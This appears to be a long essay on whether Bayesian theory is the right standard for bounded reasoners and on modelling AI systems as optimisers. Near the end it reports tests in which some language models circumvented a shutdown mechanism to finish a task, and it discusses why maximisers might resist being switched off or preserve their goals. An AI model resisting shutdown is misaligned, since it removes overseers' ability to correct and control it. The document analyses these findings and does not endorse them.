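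Training can also move a model away from heuristics. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without specific training, models that recommend products often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of Bayesian reasoning and concluded that the skill carried over to new domains.

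*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model with 9 billion parameters. In the main task, the model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, then sees which flight the user wanted. This repeats for five rounds. One version of the model learned from the user's true choices. The other learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant doesn't know the preferences either. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on true choices 69%. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance.

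The assistant may be the better teacher because its recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far, while a true choice in the first round depends on preferences that the model can't yet infer. But one of the two versions was trained to agree with the assistant, so its higher agreement score doesn't show that it reasons in a Bayesian way.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal activity. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from both models, more accurately from the Bayes-trained one. They then inserted the pattern for a particular preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time. The model trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, close to chance, so the information it held about preferences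 had little effect on its recommendations. When the researchers fed each model's decoded beliefs into an ordinary expected-utility calculation, agreement with the assistant rose by nine points for the model trained on true choices and by only two for the Bayes-trained one.

This evidence suggests that the Bayes-trained model computes partly with something like credences, but they are hard to locate. Changing the model's activity at a single layer and word had no effect. The researchers had to change it at eight layers across 33 tokens to alter what the model recommended.

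## Is Bayesian theory a law or one tool among many?

Some of the methods described so far use Bayes' rule, while others do well without storing any probabilities. Whether Bayesian theory is the right standard for judging them is a separate question. Everyone in this dispute agrees that an agent with limited computation can't compute exact Bayesian updates, but they disagree about how the ideal is useful if no agent can reach it.

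### The argument that Bayes' rule is a law

In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Yudkowsky argues that Bayesian theory is a law that holds for every method of reasoning, including methods that never use it. He first distinguishes laws from recipes. On open ground, walking straight from A to C is never longer than going by way of B. This is true even if the walker doesn't know which route is which. But it doesn't mean everyone should take the direct route, which may have stairs that a wheelchair user has to avoid. Similarly, if a phone app that maps a maze finds shorter paths than the rule of keeping one hand on the wall, the app is better, and we can measure the paths without knowing how either method works.

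His next premise is that Bayes' rule sets a limit on how well any method can respond to evidence. Physics has a similar limit for engines that run on heat. None can be more efficient than the ideal engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824, which nobody can build. The Bayesian limit concerns accuracy. Suppose the compressor operator hears the alarm, announces a credence q in a cracked seal, and incurs a logarithmic loss. The operator's posterior is 0.15, so the expected loss is

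0.15 × (−ln q) + 0.85 × (−ln(1 − q))

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.15, where it is 0.42. It rises to 0.69 for announcing 0.5 and 1.97 for announcing 0.9. In Yudkowsky's words, "you can't get a higher expected score by making any different update".

Yudkowsky concludes that we can judge any method against this limit, whatever process it uses. Engineers use Carnot's limit this way. Heat leaking from the combustion chamber is one reason a real engine falls short of it, so they try to prevent the leak. He admits that people misuse ideals. Some mistake their favourite method for the law, and others trust a neat theorem whose assumptions are false, as when a trading firm treats mortgage defaults as independent.

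Schwarz similarly distinguishes the standard for judging choices from the procedure for making them. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he gives the example of a musician who would probably ruin a performance by trying to compute the expected utility of every possible next note. He adds that people value keeping to their plans and habits, which helps make the habitual act the best one given their own beliefs and desires. Valuing a habit makes the standard easier to meet, but it doesn't show that the habit was worth acquiring.

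### What the limit depends on

The Bayesian limit depends on a prior, which may be wrong, whereas Carnot's limit depends on two temperatures that an engineer can measure. An engine that runs between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work. The expected losses above assume that one compressor in a hundred has a cracked seal. If the true figure is one in five, 82% of alarms come from cracked seals. An operator who updates correctly from the wrong prior and announces 0.15 then has an average loss of about 1.6, while a colleague who never updates and always says 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

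The law therefore means that reasoners can't expect, by their own beliefs, to do better with a different update, though another method may in fact be more accurate. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) relies on this difference between expected and actual accuracy. It argues that reasoners should care first about approaching the truth as data accumulate, and about whether events they call 95% probable happen 95% of the time. Every Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, even one whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 1% of the time. Some non-Bayesian methods guarantee calibration under weak assumptions, even with limited data.

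One commenter on that essay asks why a prior that captured everything the agent knew would be far from the truth, and suggests that this mostly happens when people choose their priors carelessly. The author replies that even a carefully chosen prior is not guaranteed to be close. John Norton's *Not Bayes* makes the more basic objection that attempts to justify probabilities by accuracy scores are circular. The compressor example illustrates the problem, because its expected loss is already an average weighted by probabilities.

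An agent that trusts its prior and likelihoods still has no reason to update other than by Bayes' rule. But the comparison with Carnot makes the law sound stronger than it is, because Carnot's limit on an engine holds even if the engineer is wrong about the boiler's temperature.

### Choosing the problem comes first

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, thinks Bayesian theory solves a small and easy problem. On his website Meaningness, he points out that anyone applying it must first specify the hypotheses, what counts as evidence and, for a decision, the possible actions, after which only arithmetic remains.

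His example is the search for the cause of manic depression. For every grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain is the sole cause. Researchers never consider these hypotheses, and the rules of probability don't explain how researchers leave them out. Researchers also have to choose a vocabulary. "Sadness" probably lumps together several things that an explanation must distinguish, while a list of the voltages of all the neurons in a brain makes billions of distinctions that almost certainly don't matter. Researchers need a description that makes the right distinctions and is small enough to work with, but they can't be sure which distinctions are right until they solve the problem.

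Chapman also describes his own work on robot planning. In the standard example, a robot that can move only one block at a time has to put a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it puts red on green first, it is stuck. Chapman used mathematical logic, without probabilities, to develop a method that always finds a plan if one exists. He also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and so almost certainly intractable.

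Since people act sensibly all the time, David Chapman and his colleague Phil Agre concluded that researchers had formulated the problem badly. They wrote programs that stored no probabilities. The programs handled random events and limited information by checking what was relevant at each moment, much as a cook watches scrambled eggs instead of planning every stir.

A Bayesian might suspect that Chapman used probabilities unconsciously when he solved the planning problem. Chapman compares this to a "God of the gaps" argument, which credits God with whatever science hasn't explained. The suspicion can't extend to his programs, because anyone can read their code. The code is good evidence of how the programs work, but Yudkowsky's law is a standard for results. If a program lost points by failing to use available evidence, Yudkowsky could still count that as a shortfall. Chapman's stronger point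 is that much of reasoning happens before there are any probabilities to update.

### Does probability extend logic?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probability theory extends logic to uncertain statements and is the only consistent way to reason about them. He relied on a theorem by Richard Cox, which derives the rules of probability from a few intuitive requirements on degrees of plausibility. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman objects that this theorem concerns only propositional logic, which combines whole statements using "and", "or" and "not". Predicate calculus also has "for all" and "there exists", so it can express relations among several objects. Chapman argues that probability theory can't represent such relations by itself, even with unlimited computation.

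Chapman illustrates this with the claim that every vertebrate has exactly one father. If DNA tests indicate that one animal has two fathers, this should weaken the general claim, but he says that probability theory alone doesn't cover the inference from that animal to all vertebrates.

Van Horn's *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* (2017) defends Jaynes with a new version of Cox's result. It starts from four requirements, including that irrelevant information must not change a plausibility, and concludes that plausibilities must behave like proportions of possible cases. For example, if all we know is "a or b", three combinations of true and false remain, and a is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. This theorem is also about propositional logic, and Van Horn agrees that probability theory doesn't extend predicate calculus, which he sees as a tool for building the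 models that probabilities are then applied to.

A commenter on Van Horn's post suggests assigning probabilities to possible worlds. If there are ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, there are about a million possible worlds, and "all ravens are black" is true in 1,024 of them. The same approach works for Edward. Suppose a biologist is 99% confident that every vertebrate has one father and gives a 1% probability to one in a thousand having two. The test reports two fathers for 99% of the animals that have two and for one in 100,000 of those that have one. A report that Edward has two fathers lowers the biologist's confidence that every vertebrate has one father from 99% to about 50%.

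This calculation uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, but only after someone has written down the general claim and its rival. The approach is also harder to apply to infinitely many objects. In the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system, generalisations about them start with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Chapman and Van Horn agree on the main mathematical point, so their disagreement about whether probability extends logic is largely about which logic they mean.

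### Is the ideal a kind of thinking?

Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) questions whether the ideal can teach us anything about reasoning. Ngo adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine that consists only of a gigantic table listing the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. The machine would act like a perfectly intelligent agent, but studying it wouldn't help anyone understand intelligence, because it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks Solomonoff's ideal predictor has a similar defect, because simulating every possible universe is a different kind of activity from selecting a few ideas and working with them.

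Ngo also argues that "be more like an ideal Bayesian" is bad advice if people take it literally. An ideal Bayesian never changes its mind by rethinking old evidence. It considers every hypothesis, including that an evil demon is deceiving it, and gains nothing from making predictions before it sees the results. A person who copied these habits would reason worse. Bayesians reply that people should use common sense about which habits to copy, but then much of the guidance comes from common sense rather than the Bayesian ideal. The remaining advice, such as to start from base rates, doesn't need that ideal to justify it, and non-Bayesian statisticians give it too.

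Several commenters reply that scientists often learn from limits they can't reach. Thermodynamics describes what happens with infinitely many particles, and it works well for real gases. Studying optics may help someone work out that a line that looks bent is straight, even though it doesn't improve their eyesight. A more cautious reply is that researchers should check whether a limit is informative in each new field. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical on real computers.

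Another objection is that credences apply to statements that are either true or false, while much of what people know consists of models that are only roughly right. The Earth is nearly a sphere, since its radius differs by only about 0.3% between the equator and the poles, but it has mountains, so it is not exactly one. An agent that considers only exact truth should give "the Earth is a sphere" and "the Earth is flat" the same credence of zero, although the first is far more accurate. On this view, Bayesian theory covers the special case in which someone has already built all the relevant models and exactly one of them is true.

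Bayesians can reply that the agent should state how accurate it thinks a model is. For example, "The Earth is within 0.5% of a sphere" is true. Ordinary Bayesian cluster models can represent vague categories by grouping things by their features and giving each thing a probability of belonging to each group. Bayesians can also handle unsettled meanings. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, without having considered whether people who live on as computer simulations would count. A listener can treat the meaning of "extinct" as a hidden variable and remain uncertain about it, even after learning every physical fact about the friend.

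These replies handle vagueness well and show that a Bayesian doesn't need a new kind of truth, but they don't explain how anyone constructs a better model. An error margin of 0.5% allows for a slightly flattened Earth, but someone still has to think of that shape.

### What counts as approximating the ideal?

If the Bayesian ideal is to be useful, real agents should come close to it in some sense. Cognitive scientists often say that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, suggests that people normally use the word "approximation" when someone is deliberately looking for a solution that takes less computation, when the method comes close to the correct answer, or both. A physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets usually meets both conditions.

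Levy contrasts this with a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In the model, people mentally simulate the tower, allowing for uncertainty about where the blocks are. Its creators estimate that people run three to seven simulations. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate from five simulations is typically wrong by about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for 2,000 simulations. People also don't seem to choose this shortcut deliberately, so neither condition holds.

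In one experiment, people judged a tower more likely to fall with its red blocks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Defenders of the model propose that this happens because people sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may be how the mind works, but it doesn't make the judgement rational. A model can include a method that statisticians use to approximate Bayesian inference even if the mind it describes is far from Bayesian.

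Levy still treats the Bayesian ideal as a standard for the best possible performance. In his view, resource rationality concerns a different question, which is how to achieve one's goals with limited means rather than what the evidence supports. This agrees with Yudkowsky's position that a standard can apply to agents that can't meet it. But outside small problems, nobody can compute the ideal answer, so nobody can measure directly how far an agent is from it.

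### Standards that a limited agent can meet

Some researchers prefer standards that an agent with limited computation can fully meet. Computer scientists already use such a standard when they call a sorting method optimal. They compare it with what is possible for methods that have to examine the items, not with an ideal machine that sorts a list without looking at them. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 19 million. Merge sort is therefore close to optimal by a standard that applies to programs people can run. A regret bound is a similar standard when an algorithm achieves the best possible bound.

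The case for such standards is that an unreachable ideal gives little guidance on how to approach it. An agent can't minimise its distance from an answer it can't compute, and copying one feature of the ideal can backfire, as it does when the walker leaves the wall to follow the shortest path. When an agent notices that two of its credences conflict, the laws of probability require a change but don't specify which credence is wrong.

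A good theory of approximation may make the original ideal less important. Logical induction grew out of work on an ideal prior for mathematical statements. Researchers found that methods for approximating the prior had desirable properties themselves, and eventually built the theory around such properties. The prices that logical induction assigns to statements still approach a probability distribution in the limit, but the theory is mainly valuable for its results about the prices before the limit.

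Game theory offers another example. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, so knowing that the other drivers are rational doesn't tell a driver which side to choose. Theories of learning describe how players could reach an equilibrium through experience. If each player makes well-calibrated forecasts of the others and chooses the best response to them, their behaviour over many rounds approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a signal, such as a traffic light, as long as the others do. If no feasible way of learning led to an equilibrium, we would have less reason to call that equilibrium rational.

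Bayesian theory can remain just as important for agents with limited resources. The complete class theorem derives probabilities from a willingness to accept any change of strategy that helps in some possible world and does no harm in any. An agent could make such changes without using probabilities, but limited agents rarely find any. They usually have to weigh a gain in one situation against a loss in another, and probabilities are useful for that.

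A standard has to be demanding as well as achievable to be worth adopting, and standards that agents can meet may also demand too little. Unless P = NP, no fast method for estimating conditional probabilities can offer a better guarantee than always answering 0.5, and a logical inductor can be absurdly wrong for a trillion days.

### An astronomer without the right hypothesis

A scientist who hasn't yet thought of the right explanation is a hard case for all these views. By the 1880s, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Suppose an astronomer in 1890 considers three possible causes, with a credence of 0.6 in an undiscovered planet, 0.3 in a ring of dust and 0.1 in a slight flattening of the Sun. A search that had a 10% chance of missing such a planet finds none. By Bayes' rule, the credences become 0.13 for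 the planet, 0.65 for the dust and 0.22 for the flattened Sun. The astronomer has updated correctly but is now more confident in the dust, which is a wrong explanation, because the right one, general relativity, wasn't on the list.

On Yudkowsky's view, this falls short of the ideal, since an agent with unlimited computation would have considered general relativity from the start. Once the theory was available, the law could also explain why Mercury's orbit supported it so strongly, because the theory implied a drift of 43 arcseconds without any adjustment, while an astronomer could choose the mass of a dust ring to fit many figures. But in 1890 the law offered little help. The astronomer could have reserved some credence for "something else", but that hypothesis gives the observations no definite probability. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that none of the usual theorems in favour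 of Bayesian reasoning fully covers a problem as complex as Einstein's.

Chapman's account fits the history better. The three hypotheses all concerned matter that astronomers had overlooked or misdescribed, whereas Einstein's solution required a new description of space and time. Chapman recommends working through specific examples, solving a simpler version of the problem first, and alternating between formulating the problem and solving it. This advice is sensible but applies to almost any hard problem, and it wouldn't have helped the astronomer towards relativity.

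The view that models can be roughly right explains why astronomers kept using Newton's theory. The theory accounted for about 532 of the 575 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit turns each century, so it was an excellent model even if it wasn't exactly true.

An achievable standard would give the astronomer a procedure to follow. For example, they could keep adding hypotheses and switch to any new one that predicts better, as Laskey's bounded Bayesian does. But this procedure guarantees success only in the long run. Like the other approaches, it doesn't supply the missing idea, and if it tries theories in an arbitrary order, it might not reach general relativity in the astronomer's lifetime.

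### Which disagreements are substantive?

Part of the dispute is about words. In an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes, Chapman defines rationalism as the claim that "one weird trick" guarantees correct thinking. The writer Julia Galef replies that there is one correct standard in theory, but no single rule could approximate it in practice. She says people can instead look for a collection of tricks that bring them closer to it. Neither thinks that anyone should apply Bayes' rule to every problem. Much of the disagreement about whether Bayesian theory is "the" standard disappears once people specify whether they are judging an answer or the person who gave it. For example, a teacher can mark an answer wrong without blaming a pupil who had only ten seconds to work it out.

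Yudkowsky and Chapman disagree substantively about whether there are laws for choosing hypotheses and vocabularies. Yudkowsky suspects that there are, and would use rough rules while looking for them. Chapman doesn't expect any simple piece of mathematics to explain how people figure things out, and hopes only for heuristics that work on particular kinds of problem. Solomonoff induction avoids the need to choose by including every computable hypothesis, which no limited agent can do.

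People also disagree about whether looking for Bayesian structure leads to better methods. One commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* describes repairing a large company's spelling checker. The code was spread over many files, and nobody remembered that it was essentially combining a prior with evidence. After reconstructing the formula, the commenter noticed that two exponents differed for no apparent reason. They differed because some of the test data had also been used in training. Correcting this and making the exponents equal improved the program considerably. The Bayesian ideal helped the commenter find the fault, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

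*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* offers evidence on the other side. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, doesn't correspond exactly to any proper prior, and statisticians can explain why it works without one. According to the essay, Bayesian theory also led some of its supporters in Jaynes's time to argue against randomised experiments. A Bayesian commenter replies that a very wide prior gives practically the same line as least squares. This makes least squares compatible with Bayes, but doesn't show that looking for a prior would have been a good way to discover it. Both sides rely on a few selected cases, and neither compares people who design methods with the Bayesian ideal in mind to people who don't.

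## What follows for modelling intelligence as optimisation

People need to predict what capable agents will do, whether or not they agree on how to judge those agents. A common method is to work out what would best serve an agent's goals and assume the agent will do it. This can work without knowing how the agent thinks. An amateur playing a chess champion can't guess the champion's moves but can safely predict who will win. The method is less reliable for an agent that has limited computation and relies partly on heuristics.

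### Three meanings of "optimiser"

Calling an agent an optimiser can mean that it contains an explicit optimiser, a part that compares options by a stored measure of value and picks the best. It can mean only that the agent can be described as if it were maximising some utility function, one that ranks whatever it does highest. Or it can mean that the agent reliably steers towards certain outcomes, reaching them from many starting points and despite obstacles.

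One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees but contains no explicit optimiser. A route planner with an old map contains one, but it may keep sending drivers to a bridge that has collapsed. We can describe both devices as if they were optimising, but we could describe a stone the same way by assigning a high utility to lying still.

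The claims also support different predictions. If an agent steers towards an outcome, blocking one route should lead it to try another. If an explicit optimiser controls all its behaviour, changing the stored measure of value should redirect all of that behaviour. An as-if description supports neither prediction unless we also assume something about which utility function the agent has.

### The coherence argument

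The best-known reason to expect capable agents to act like expected-utility maximisers is a coherence argument about trades. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a version inspired by the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This version is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least roughly as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. The argument's conclusion is only that AGI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

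The argument starts from a theorem about four conditions on an agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
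4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The argument then needs three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of these conditions will accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. AGI won't be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

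Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time to swap for the one it prefers. It starts with an apple and £1. It pays a penny for a banana, another for a carrot and a third to get the apple back, which leaves it with the apple and 97 pence. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one penny. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

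Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any chance of a terrible outcome will pay a penny to avoid a risk of it, whether that risk is 10% or 0.001%. It gets something for its penny each time, so it has no sure loss. Designers may want such preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes that an instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of success at a task. An AI that followed this rule would violate continuity, since no chance of success could compensate for even a small risk of disobeying.

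Completeness is also disputed. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, and £10 more or less on either salary doesn't change that. They might swap Rome for Paris, then Paris for the Rome job at £10 less, and end up worse off. But they can avoid this by remembering the original offer and refusing anything worse. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump establishes completeness for AGI, though Bales suspects that one does. The argument could still work despite these problems if it used a weaker theorem or treated continuity as a simplifying assumption.

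### Does capability remove exploitable patterns?

The case for the second premise is that AGI will result from much work and selection. Developers try to make systems more competent, customers and investors favour those that perform best, and AI helps to improve its successors. This process should remove exploitable preferences if they waste resources.

But an agent only needs to avoid losses that it would face in practice. Someone can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Suppose removing one cycle from an agent's preferences costs $1,000 in computation, and there is a 2% chance that someone will exploit the cycle and cause a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is only $100, so the agent should keep the cycle. Bales adds that coherent preferences do not protect against fraud, threats or traders with better information,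 and developers may do more good by improving the agent's knowledge of the stock market.

Full coherence may also be intractable, since finding the best act among detailed possibilities is hard whatever method the agent uses. A coarser model of the world makes the problem easier but leaves out differences that may matter.

Some successful institutions are exploitable in principle. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans.

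| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards vote this way, presumably because the cycles do little damage or because voting has other benefits. There is some evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the conditions for being modelled as optimisers. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, so its preferences can conflict in more ways.

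An agent with cyclic preferences may even have a reason to preserve them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor might then pay to replace C with A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

People who expect training to produce coherence can reply that training need not remove every cycle in an agent's preferences. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Bales accepts a weak version of this, in which AGI comes closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, particularly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. A program that made 10,000 bad fruit trades a day would lose £100 a day, and its developers would soon notice. So the pressure should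 make an agent more coherent where inconsistency regularly causes losses, but it may not change the agent's other preferences.

### Almost any behaviour fits some utility function

The third premise fails if the utility function can be anything. The fruit trader's choices look inconsistent only if we assume it values an apple equally at all times. It might value a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. In that case, it got what it wanted each time for a penny. More generally, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, much as an economist can redefine utilities to fit the diner who orders the second most expensive wine.

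An as-if model makes predictions only if we restrict the utility function and the credences before seeing the behaviour. Bales suggests studying current AI techniques for clues about what future systems will value, or assuming that their utility functions will be fairly simple. But someone who knows what an agent wants may be able to predict most of what matters without showing that its preferences satisfy the four conditions. Bales therefore recommends using several models of AGI together, including informal models of goal-directed behaviour.

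### Which predictions change for a mixed agent

Suppose a software agent buys parts for a factory and has to minimise cost. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each supplier is to deliver late, then chooses the order with the lowest expected cost. But it considers only the 20 suppliers on a list, and it pays any bill under $500 without checking it.

An observer who treats the agent as a cost minimiser will correctly predict that it leaves a supplier whose deliveries become unreliable. The observer will wrongly expect it to notice when a supplier charges twice for a $4,990 order, the second time as ten bills of $499. The agent pays all ten, and it doesn't look for a cheaper supplier outside its list. A maximiser should rarely make large mistakes that it could easily avoid, but a mixed agent can repeat such a mistake for years if the mistake falls under a rule that nobody checks.

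The two models also differ in what happens when goals change. If the factory decides to reduce pollution as well as cost, its engineers can add pollution to the utility function, and the agent will rank suppliers differently. The list and the payment rule will stay the same until someone rewrites them.

The difference matters most for actions that nobody has seen the agent take. A maximiser with almost any task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The purchasing agent would also buy more parts if it stayed on, but disabling the off switch isn't one of the options it compares.

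General-purpose language models have a much wider range of options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes tests in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This looks like working around an obstacle to reach a goal. However, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. A simple desire to finish the task doesn't explain that difference. A mixed-agent model is consistent with the difference but wouldn't have predicted its direction.

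Treating an agent as an optimiser is therefore most reliable when we know its goal independently of the behaviour we want to predict, the agent has had plenty of feedback in similar situations, and it considers the relevant options. When these conditions don't hold, the model may still be useful as a cautious assumption about what a capable adversary might do.

### When a bounded agent rewrites itself

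Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a future version of itself is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016, showing that the ability to rewrite itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges future changes by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this ability can harm an agent that optimises imperfectly.

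In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 per step and multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for each step of delay. From any point on, the most it can earn is therefore 1/(1 − γ). It can rewrite itself completely at any time, rewriting has no direct effect on its rewards or on the world, and no human corrects it. The agent may be imperfect in four ways:

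- Its choices may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε.
- Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to ε.
- It may discount the future too steeply.

An agent with the first imperfection can deteriorate exponentially. By step t, its expected loss of future value can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

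This follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent's first choice can be off by at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed the most the agent could lose.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent can earn at most 10 from any point. It might adopt a policy that performs perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing forever. Measured from the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowed error. Measured from step 67, it is the full 10. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself and stayed within 0.01 of the optimum at every step could never fail this way. With γ at 0.99, the collapse could come only after more than 900 steps.

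The other three imperfections don't get worse over time. An agent with mistaken beliefs or values still chooses what it judges best, so it won't adopt a policy it considers worse. With the same numbers, an error in the utility function loses at most 0.2 out of 10, and an error in the probabilities about 1.65, however long the agent runs.

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can deteriorate almost as fast as the exponential bound allows, but they don't predict that every such agent will. If people care less about the distant future, the agent's loss is only 0.01 by their standard. The result is more troubling if designers added discounting merely to make planning tractable. The result also weakens the prediction that capable agents will preserve their goals, because even a tiny error in judging a change can lead to a large loss later.

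### Unfamiliar biases

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, raises a related worry in a post, *Biased AI heuistics*. People understand human biases fairly well and can reason about ideal agents, but a very capable AI might have a huge number of heuristics that no human shares. For example, it might change its views too quickly, but only on some subjects and for some kinds of information.

An engineer who noticed that an AI overreacted to every compressor alarm could correct for the error. That would be much harder if the AI overreacted only to alarms from certain machines at certain times of year.

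One commenter on the post argues that heuristics should be easier for an outsider to predict than ideal reasoning because they take less computation. This is true of a single known rule, such as take-the-best, but it's less reassuring when there are thousands of unknown rules whose effects depend on one another. Another commenter points out that people function well despite their biases. Armstrong agrees that the AI might too, but its competence would not help the people trying to ensure that it behaves well.

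Humans might also be able to exploit an agent's unfamiliar weaknesses if they can find them. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) challenges the assumption that people could not reliably outsmart a superintelligent system. An adversary who knew about the purchasing agent's $500 rule, for example, could exploit it no matter how well the agent estimated delivery times.

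### Other models of a bounded agent

One alternative keeps a single utility function but makes precise choices expensive. The agent starts with default probabilities q(a) for its actions, such as its habits, and moves to new probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The second term is a penalty for departing from the defaults, and a higher β reduces it. The solution is to choose each action with probability proportional to q(a) × exp(β × U(a)). With two options, equal defaults and a β of 2, the agent picks the better option 88% of the time if it is better by 1, but only 55% of the time if it is better by 0.1. If habit favours the worse option by nine to one, the agent picks the better one only 45% of the time even when the difference is 1. Mistakes should therefore become rarer as the stakes rise, unless habit favours the worse option.

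Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, combine noisy choice with other limits. An agent in their model can discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last action out of habit, and sometimes choose at random. Suppose an agent would make a certain contribution to a shared fund 80% of the time with full planning and 10% of the time with one-step planning. If it plans only one step ahead in a quarter of its decisions, and picks at random from 11 possible amounts in 11% of cases, it makes that contribution 57% of the time. An observer who assumed perfect planning might wrongly conclude that the agent cares little about others.

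A coalition model treats the agent as several sub-agents with different preferences. Each may be consistent, but their combined choices can form cycles, as the board's votes do. A third model, sometimes called shard theory, describes an agent as a set of drives learned in particular contexts. A drive for politeness, for example, might control its conversations and have no effect on how it writes code. These models predict different choices.

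| Model | Repeated choices between two options | Majority choices among three options, in pairs | The same outcomes in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function with noise | Vary most when the options are close in value | No cycles, if the defaults are equal | Same ranking |
| Coalition | Vary with which sub-agent prevails | Stable cycles are possible | Ranking changes if the sub-agents' influence does |
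| Context-dependent drives | Fairly stable in one context | Cycles are possible if the pairs appear in different contexts | Ranking may change sharply |

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single utility function could describe a language model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting the options in both orders and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

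They then gave every outcome an average utility and a variance. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fitted model predicts that the language model will choose the better one 84% of the time. These predictions were more accurate for more capable language models. Preference cycles also became rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of the triples tested in the largest models, whereas choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

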